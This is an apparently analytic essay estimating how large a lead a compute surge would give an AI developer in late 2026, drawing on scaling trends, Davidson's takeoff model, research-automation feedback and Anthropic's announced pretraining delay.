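Pretraining loss may be a better guide to capability than compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability across changes in a model's size and design, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A run a hundred times larger would probably need new data, so loss is less useful for predicting the effects of a surge. Berti and colleagues describe researchers who adapted the same Llama model to new languages with two different mixtures of text. The resulting models predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their benchmark scores differed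 by up to seven points. A forecast of the loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have, as critics complained after GPT-3.

Another approach is to look for warning signs inside the model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each model abruptly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Before this ability appeared, each model formed a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The timing of this component predicted the timing of the ability very closely (a rank correlation of 0.977) and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

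Howe then held the forecasting rule constant and tested it on 20 new runs with altered models or data. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. But the rule gave false alarms in an artificial language where the simpler component was useful on its own. Howe had prevented ten models from learning the full ability there, and the component still formed in all ten, triggering a false alarm each time. Adding a second signal, based on the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

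A similar method at the frontier would give about 15 days' warning in a 100-day run. That might be enough time to pause and test the model, but the warning would come long after the decision to spend the money. The method also works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and Howe's models had just a few layers.

### Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

A jump on one benchmark may have little effect on the economy, so a broader measure is more useful for judging a surge. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asked how much the effective compute used in training would have to increase to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted AI as able to do a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the changes needed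 to use it and could make them within a year.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the gap at about 3.5 orders of magnitude in the median case, 1 in the aggressive case and 8 in the conservative one. The table compares these gaps with a hundredfold surge that starts exactly at the 20% point. The last column shows how much of each gap the surge's lead over its rivals covers after a two-year delay, when that lead is only 0.7 orders of magnitude.

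| Case | Gap, orders of magnitude | Share of the gap a hundredfold surge covers | Lead over rivals after two years, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | all of it | 69% |
| Median | 3.5 | 57% | 20% |
| Conservative | 8 | 25% | 9% |

How many more tasks AI could do after covering 57% of the gap depends on where the remaining tasks fall within it. If they are spread evenly, the surge would raise the share of tasks AI can do from 20% to 66% in the median case and to 40% in the conservative one. If most of them are near the far end, the increase would be much smaller.

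Davidson says the gap could be narrow because modest differences in brain size seem to have large effects on intelligence, and because it is hard to automate just a fifth of a job without being able to do much of the rest. But Davidson says it could also be wide, since the economy contains a huge variety of tasks and AI seems much better suited to some than to others. Davidson calls the size of the gap very uncertain and says the evidence only weakly constrains it.

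The model behind these estimates assumes that capabilities improve continuously, but in its median case AI takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. Effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year over that period, partly because AI helps with the research. If the surge in spending comes during those years, a few years of progress can matter greatly, even if Christiano is right that there are no sudden jumps.

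In Davidson's simulations that cross the gap in less than a year, one of the main causes is that the gap is small and there is plenty of room to devote more of the world's chips to the largest training run. There is still room, because even the largest known run used only a small share of the world's AI chips.

### Where the gap begins in late 2026

When Davidson wrote the report, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He based this on estimates of the AI market of $10 billion to $100 billion, well below the roughly $0.5 trillion a year that automating 1% of tasks would add to world output. Automating 20% would add about $10 trillion a year.

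AI spending has now passed the first of these figures, but spending reflects investors' expectations rather than what AI produces. Measuring AI's output would not be enough either, because Davidson's measure covers everything organisations could automate within a year if they tried, including tasks people still do. He warned that this share would be hard to measure in practice.

His framework also allows an estimate from compute. Davidson's median guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to train with the methods of 2020. The report's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, slightly wider than the median in the slides, which puts the 20% point at 10<sup>32</sup>. GPT-6 Astra used perhaps 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and six years of better methods make each of those operations worth many from 2020. The result depends on how fast methods have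 improved:

| Yearly gain from better methods since 2020 | Astra's effective compute, in 2020 FLOP | Position relative to the 20% point | Position after a hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2.0 orders of magnitude below | at the 20% point |
| 4.5-fold | 1.2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 0.9 below | 27% of the way across the gap |
| 10-fold | 1.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 1.2 above | 80% of the way across |

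The rate of algorithmic progress had only a modest effect on the number of years, but it makes a large difference here because the progress accumulates over six years and determines where the surge starts. The requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP is even less certain and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Tests of current models also suggest that the frontier is near the start of the gap. The best models still do better on self-contained software tasks than on messier work, which makes up a large part of the economy, so AI may have passed the 20% point in software but not in cognitive work as a whole. If so, a hundredfold surge now would have much larger consequences than one in 2020, when even the resulting model would have been far below the 20% point.

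### Adding thresholds to an estimate

A surge that buys only a few years of AI progress could still have a large effect if those years take AI past an important threshold, though the threshold does not change how many years the surge buys.

An estimate can account for this by including the chance that the surge crosses a threshold. Suppose an important ability is equally likely to appear anywhere in the next eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. An immediate hundredfold surge would have a 25% chance of reaching it.

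With a two-year delay, the calculation must include rivals' progress. If each year their runs grow 4.5-fold and methods improve threefold, their effective compute rises by 2.3 orders of magnitude before the surge is ready. That gives them a 28% chance of reaching the ability by then without any surge. There is a 9% chance that the ability first appears within the 0.7 orders of magnitude between them and the new model. In that case, the developer behind the surge would have the ability to itself for at most about seven months, unless the ability sped up its research.

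## Whether a surge changes the later rate of progress

The estimates in years assume that progress returns to its old pace after a surge, so capability jumps above the trend and then stays the same distance ahead. But a surge could also change the later rate of progress, and the gap would then widen or close.

It helps to count progress in years' worth at the old rate. If a surge adds a step of *L*, and progress afterwards runs at *r* times the old rate, then after *t* years

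gap to the trend = *L* + (*r* − 1) × *t*

The table follows a hundredfold surge that arrives at once and is worth 1.8 years, with made-up values of *r*.

| Years after the surge | No surge | Step only (*r* = 1) | Step, then a faster pace (*r* = 1.5) | Step, then a slower pace (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
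| 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

After five years, the faster path is 4.3 years' worth of progress above the trend, and the slower path has dropped just below it. When *r* is 1.5, after about three and a half years the change in slope adds more than the step.

Even the step-only path requires growing budgets, because the developer has to keep increasing its compute at the usual rate from a level a hundred times higher. If it trains one model at that level and then makes no further progress, the trend catches up in 1.8 years.

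### More compute for experiments

If developers buy new chips for a surge, researchers can use them for experiments after the training run. Borrowing chips wouldn't add any for later research, and it may even slow research down because developers would have to interrupt many of their experiments during the run.

More experiments would speed up the search for better methods, but probably only temporarily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping up the same percentage growth has required ever more research effort. If AI research works the same way, a one-off increase in effort speeds up progress for a while before the pace drifts back to normal, leaving a second, delayed step forward.

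The size of the effect depends on the return to research, which is how much training efficiency eventually improves when research effort rises. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown roughly threefold a year. At that return, doubling research effort would eventually double training efficiency.

Suppose experiments account for half of research spending, and a surge increases the compute for them tenfold. If companies spend their money where it does the most good, total research effort rises by a factor of 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2. Methods eventually become 3.2 times more efficient than they would have been without the surge. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold a year, this additional gain is worth about five months of progress. It would be smaller if researchers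 lacked the time or ideas to use that many chips.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A surge could have a larger effect by bringing forward AI systems that do research themselves. More capable AI adds to the labour available for research. This extra labour helps produce better methods, though research also depends on compute for experiments. Better methods make the next AI systems more capable, and the cycle repeats.

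In a paper first released in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues work out when this cycle can produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and training compute stay fixed. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

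The condition is a product of three terms:

return to research × rise in research effort from greater capability × rise in capability from better methods > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The team measures capability on a scale where its natural logarithm rises by 1 with each ECI point. The first term is about 1. For the third, they use 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, based on how ECI rises with training compute across models. The cycle therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

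There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so the team roughly estimated it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. The natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is 0.087, or about 9% per point. This is below the threshold even with a fourfold gain, which the team thinks is very likely an overestimate.

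At 9%, the product of the three terms is 0.56. If researchers make training 10% more efficient, the extra capability eventually produces another gain of about 5.6%, then one of 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. At the threshold, each gain would be as large as the one before, and above it the gains would grow.

Feedback below the threshold can therefore still more than double the effect of a surge on capability. But rivals get the same feedback when they reach the same level. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once the field has made three more years' worth of progress. Without a surge, the pace doubles after three years, and the field has made seven years' worth of progress after five. With an immediate surge worth 1.8 years, the pace doubles after 1.2 years, and the field has made 10.6 years' worth after five. The gap in progress has doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 years' worth at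 the old rate, but the field still reaches each level only 1.8 years earlier than it would have without the surge.

The 15% threshold is also sensitive to its inputs. If methods improve tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The 6.5 points may also be too high, since the earlier estimate from Llama models (18 points for a hundredfold surge) gives only 3.9.

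| Yearly gain from better methods | ECI points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.5 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 6.5 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 26% |
| 10-fold | 3.9 | 12% |

The 9% estimate exceeds only the threshold in the second row. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, the estimate would be 4% per point, below all four thresholds. The calculation can't show whether the cycle already sustains itself, but the feedback is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called their estimates a loose first draft and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

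### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out four months after the first version of the paper. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would make the pace of progress 1.7 times the historical one. Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from their group, the AI Futures Project, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

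Because growth in training compute did not speed up, a 1.7-fold rise in the overall pace requires research methods to speed up by more than 1.7-fold. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods had been improving threefold a year, methods would now have to improve 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than the best human team working without AI.

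Davidson agrees that the evidence points to earlier automation of research, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Greater capability seems to add much more research labour than he had thought, since a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in useful labour, but research effort seems to improve capability only slightly more than he had thought.

On the strictest view, research moves only as fast as its scarcest input, so extra labour hardly helps when compute is scarce. At Anthropic, labour began growing faster but compute did not, so on this view the rate of progress should hardly have changed. It roughly doubled. Davidson concludes that the strictest view is wrong, though compute could still become the limit later.

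There are good reasons to think a surge might change the later rate of progress. AI researchers can propose more ideas than a company has chips to test. Some methods also show their value only in very large runs, so researchers might not discover them without more compute. And AI may speed up one part of the work but not another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use one unit of compute. If AI cuts one process's compute use by a factor of ten, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even if that process needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. A burst of progress would then fade until AI could improve the other process too.

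Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence for this comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier research. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration never becomes self-sustaining.

A compute bottleneck limits how much a single better model can speed up later research, but it makes additional chips more valuable to a developer that has plenty of AI researchers and too few chips for their experiments. A surge that leaves behind a large stock of chips is therefore more likely to raise the later rate of progress than one that spends everything on a single training run.

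### Spending growth used up early

Budgets can't rise without limit, so a surge may use up spending growth that would otherwise have come in later years. Suppose spending on frontier runs can rise another hundredfold before reaching a ceiling. Compute grows 4.5-fold a year because spending grows threefold and price-performance improves 1.49-fold. Without a surge, spending would reach the ceiling in 4.2 years.

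A hundredfold surge in spending reaches the higher level of compute at once. Afterwards, even if the developer keeps its budget at the new level, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. The lead in the table is the time the frontier would need to reach the same compute without a surge.

| Years after the surge | Compute without the surge | Compute with the surge | Lead in years of compute growth |
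|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 149 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 222 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 91 | 331 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 410 | 493 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 734 | 734 | 0 |

The entire lead in compute disappears as the ordinary frontier catches up with the ceiling. It would make little difference if the ceiling rose with the economy, at perhaps 3% a year, because both paths would eventually gain equally. The developer still gets four years of using better models and doing research with them, and keeps whatever it learns.

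But the ceiling itself may move. When the paper's model includes the wider economy, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data. This cycle already exists to some extent, since AI revenue is growing around threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But most of the companies' spending still comes from investors, so the effect of a surge depends largely on whether its results persuade people to invest more. If a hundredfold run had disappointing results, investment could fall and lower the ceiling.

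Public opposition could also lower the later rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local resistance stopped in the first three months of 2026. A sudden, much larger building programme might provoke more resistance.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

If a surge does use up later growth, forecasts of a compute slowdown show what the following years might look like. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that growth in time horizons slows in proportion to growth in compute:

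future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They estimated the ratio from OpenAI's models, which had the most data, and used the company's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. After 2030, they assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

In 2025, time horizons doubled every 135 days. If compute growth then fell from 4.5-fold a year to the 1.49-fold that cheaper chips provide, the doubling time would rise to about 510 days under the formula. If this slowdown began after two more doublings, it would not delay a milestone two doublings away, but it would delay one four doublings away by about two years. This is why Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays for longer tasks. Delays are also longer for higher reliability, because models reach a given time horizon at 80% success later than at 50%.

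The formula implies that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. One reason to expect this, given by Epoch AI, is that a developer with less compute can run only fewer or smaller experiments, and so finds new methods more slowly. If methods instead kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow at 58% of its old rate on a logarithmic scale, and time horizons would double about every 235 days. The actual slowdown is probably between these two cases, because researchers can make some improvements without larger experiments.

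Neither figure fits the first year or two after a surge very well, because the formula describes steady growth. Researchers would suddenly have far more compute and might find new methods faster for a while, even as growth in compute slowed.

Slower growth would also make another hundredfold jump equal to more years of progress. The jump would equal 6.7 years if improvement in methods slows in proportion to growth in compute, compared with the 3.1 years calculated earlier for methods that keep improving threefold a year.

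### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

The same conversion applies to delays. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security and alignment by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

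The AI Futures Project put the 42-day delay into its simulation of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figure is small mainly because research continues. Anthropic can keep testing ideas and improving its existing models, and the postponed run can use any better methods its researchers find in the meantime. Under the net-lead formula, a run that starts 42 days late with up-to-date methods is about 24 days behind the trend in effective compute, because it misses only the growth in compute.

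Those 24 days apply to one model, and dangerous capabilities may not arrive until a later one. If the next runs start on schedule, most of the loss disappears, leaving only the help that the delayed model would have given to research. If, for illustration, that model would have made research 5% faster than the model already in use does, going without it for six weeks would set research back by about two days. The 5% figure does not come from the simulation.

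A rule that applies to every new model has a much larger effect than the pretraining delay, which postpones a single run. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland projects that the 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's simulation, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both waits delay superintelligence by more than their own length because they slow every round of models improving their successors.

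*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring the delay against rivals' progress. A company's loss of six weeks from a short lead may not much change when the field reaches a dangerous capability.

The same difference applies to a surge. If a single model arrived 1.8 years early and brought later milestones forward by only 5% to 7% of that time, those milestones would come a month to a month and a half sooner. The real effect would probably be larger, because a model almost two years ahead would help researchers far more than one six weeks ahead, and purchased chips could be reused for the next training run.

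## A complete estimate with late-2026 numbers

Suppose someone decides on a surge in December 2026. The baseline is GPT-6 Astra, the largest publicly described training run. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, estimates that it took almost 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the lower end of the range that its hardware implies. The estimate below covers three kinds of surge:

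- Pooling: the government puts existing American AI computing under one developer, which trains a larger model with the same share of its chips as before.
- A national programme: the government buys new hardware and uses all of it for one run, two to three years after the decision.
- An immediate jump: a run a hundred times the size of Astra is ready at once. Nobody could arrange this, but it shows what a surge would be worth without any delay.

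### The inputs

"Low" and "high" in the table refer to the resulting lead, so the low column contains the fastest growth rates and the longest delays.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of frontier runs | 6-fold | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 4- to 6-fold measured, 3-fold a judgement |
| Yearly gain from better methods | 10-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold | judgement, from conflicting estimates |
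| Largest run of late 2026, FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | estimated from hardware |
| Pooling: multiple | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | estimated from chip counts |
| Pooling: delay | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | judgement |
| Programme: size of run, FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | calculated from budgets and chip sales |
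| Programme: delay | 3 years | 2.5 years | 2 years | construction time measured, the rest a judgement |

In 2025, Epoch AI put the gain from pooling at four to five times, and newer chip counts give a similar range. The five best-equipped developers together had 3.5 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which corresponds to ratios from 4.5 down to 3.0. The government could also take the cloud companies' other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, about 6.5 times OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI's capacity is growing faster than the world total, so this ratio should drop to about five by the end of 2026. Some of those chips are outside the United States, so five is a generous upper figure.

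The programme's run sizes come from Epoch AI's 2025 calculation, and they still hold for a programme that starts buying now. Spending $244 billion a year, the Apollo programme's rate, for three years would buy as much computing as $1.15 trillion at today's prices if price-performance improves 49% a year. At about $9 billion for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, that is enough for 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 8-bit. The high case requires 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP after only two years of purchases, which would take about $540 billion a year, less than the five largest companies are spending in 2026.

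The best evidence on the delays is Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 years for building a gigawatt-scale data centre. Site selection and test runs add some time to that. Pooling needs no construction, but the government would have to take over the chips, move customers' work off them and get scattered sites to train one model together. Nobody has done this on such a scale, so the range of three months to a year is a guess.

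The growth rate is the best measured of the inputs, but only for the past. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs also keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, training compute will grow 4.6-fold a year, very close to the central value. Once runs stop getting longer, perhaps in 2027, training compute would grow only 3.3-fold a year if it kept pace with the largest sites. That makes the high column more plausible for a programme that ends in 2029 than for pooling in 2027.

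The sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found is weak evidence for a figure above tenfold for better methods. It covers only a few months at one company, which is too short a period to project over three years, and gw argues that a one-time catch-up should be the default explanation.

### The three cases

The table shows every step of the estimate for each case. "Multiple left" is how many times larger the surge's run is than the largest ordinary run on the day the surge's compute is ready. The table gives years of trend and net lead twice, first counting compute alone and then also allowing for better methods.

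| Case | Multiple | Delay, years | Multiple left | Years of trend, compute only | Net lead, compute only | Years of trend, with methods | Net lead, with methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, low | 3.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Pooling, central | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pooling, high | 5 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Programme, low | 60 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | −0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
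| Programme, central | 133 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Programme, high | 300 | 2 | 33 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Immediate jump, low | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Immediate jump, central | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Immediate jump, high | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

In the central case, the national programme's run uses 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 133 times as much as Astra. Ordinary frontier runs grow 43-fold during the two and a half years before the compute is ready, so the programme's run is then 3.1 times as large as an ordinary one. Rivals' effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, so they close that gap in about five months.

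Pooling gives a central lead of three and a half months, two-thirds of what the programme achieves with a multiple thirty times larger. It does this well because the chips already exist. Epoch AI estimated that pooling alone would move scaling forward by about a year. That matches the central figure for years of trend on compute alone, before subtracting any delay or allowing for better methods.

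In the low cases, ordinary runs overtake the programme's planned size during the delay. At sixfold annual growth, ordinary runs become 216 times larger in three years, so a programme that planned a run 60 times the size of Astra would finish with one just over a quarter the size of the largest ordinary run. Counting compute alone, the field would have reached the programme's scale about nine months before the programme did. With better methods included, the gap is about four months, because rivals would need less time to make up the same difference in compute.

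The consequences of a negative lead depend on where the chips came from. If the programme added new chips and left the other developers alone, the field would lose nothing, and the government would own a model somewhat behind the best. If it took the other developers' chips, none of them could keep progressing at the old rate, and the country's best models could end up behind where they would otherwise have been.

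As long as the programme uses the latest methods, whether it gets ahead depends only on the multiple, the delay and the growth of frontier runs, and better methods change only the size of the lead. With a delay of two and a half years, the programme needs a multiple of 16 to draw level if frontier runs grow threefold a year, 43 if they grow 4.5-fold and 88 if they grow sixfold. If its methods were a year out of date, the central lead of five months would shrink to almost nothing. If they dated from the decision to spend, the programme would finish seven months behind.

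### Which inputs matter most

The low and high rows assume that every input is off in the same direction, which is unlikely. The next table shows how far the net lead, with better methods included, moves when one input goes from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their central values. The rows are ordered by effect on the national programme.

| Input | Pooling | National programme | Immediate jump |
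|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of frontier runs | 2.7 months | 10.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Multiple | 1.6 months | 7.4 months | fixed at 100 |
| Delay | 5.2 months | 6.9 months | fixed at zero |
| Gain from better methods | 1.7 months | 2.6 months | 10.6 months |

The growth of frontier runs matters most for the programme because it affects the lead both before and after the compute is ready. If frontier runs grew at the 3.3-fold pace of the largest data centres, the central estimate of the programme's lead would be ten months instead of five.

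The delay matters most for pooling, and it is the input with the least evidence behind it. If the government took a full year to combine the chips, the central estimate of the lead would be zero, because ordinary runs would have grown by the same factor of 4.5.

The rate at which methods improve has the least effect on the programme's lead, although estimates of that rate vary the most. The programme is only about three times ahead by the time its compute is ready, and rivals catch up within months at any plausible rate of improvement. With an immediate jump, rivals have to make up a factor of a hundred, so the rate matters much more.

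Uncertainty about how much compute the programme would get accounts for about four of the 7.4 months in the programme's multiple, and uncertainty about Astra accounts for about three. The range for Astra doesn't cover larger runs that other companies may have kept secret. If a rival already had a run three times the size of Astra, the programme's central lead would drop to a few days. An outdated baseline would overstate the lead. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the largest known run, and using it as the December 2026 frontier would double the programme's lead to ten months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so an estimate that starts from it has to subtract the growth since then.

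If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine the separate effects into a rough overall range is to square the change each input causes, add the squares and take the square root. Doing this separately for changes in each direction puts the national programme between about one month behind the trend and a little over a year ahead. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a chip shortage, for example, would slow rivals' growth but also lengthen the programme's delay. Still, this range is more realistic than the range in the low and high rows, which runs from four months behind to two years ahead.

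The ranking also depends on the ranges, several of which are judgements. Someone with good reason to believe the compute would arrive in exactly two years could remove most of the uncertainty about the delay, and should then focus on the growth rate.

### Checks for someone else's estimate

- Does the estimate count the same spending growth twice? PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after the roughly 100,000 that trained Astra. A fourfold increase of that kind is less than one year of ordinary growth. Adding it to the surge's multiple makes the lead about six months too long. A good test is to put in a developer whose runs grow exactly as fast as the trend, which should give a lead of zero.

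- Does it ignore the delay? If so, the net lead will equal the years of trend. For the national programme, the answer would be 1.9 years instead of 0.4.

- Does it mix total spending with one run's budget? OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. An estimate based on the total would show a gain where the run had actually shrunk. It can also miss a real jump. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts a frontier run's share of the world's installed AI computing at about 2.5%, so one run could grow tenfold while total spending stayed flat.

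- Does it divide effective compute by a trend in physical compute? This counts better methods in the surge but not in rivals' progress. With frontier runs growing 4.5-fold a year, the result is 1.7 times too long if methods improve threefold a year, and 2.5 times too long if they improve tenfold. For example, a run with a hundred times the compute and methods three times as efficient has 300 times the effective compute. Dividing by compute growth alone gives 3.8 years, while the correct figure is 2.2, even if rivals start without the better methods.

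- Does it name the measure of progress and the period? Epoch AI finds that the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A hundredfold surge worth 18 points is therefore 1.3 years of progress at the faster pace and 3.0 at the slower one. When two estimates agree on the size and date of a surge but differ by a factor of two in years, they have probably used different trends.
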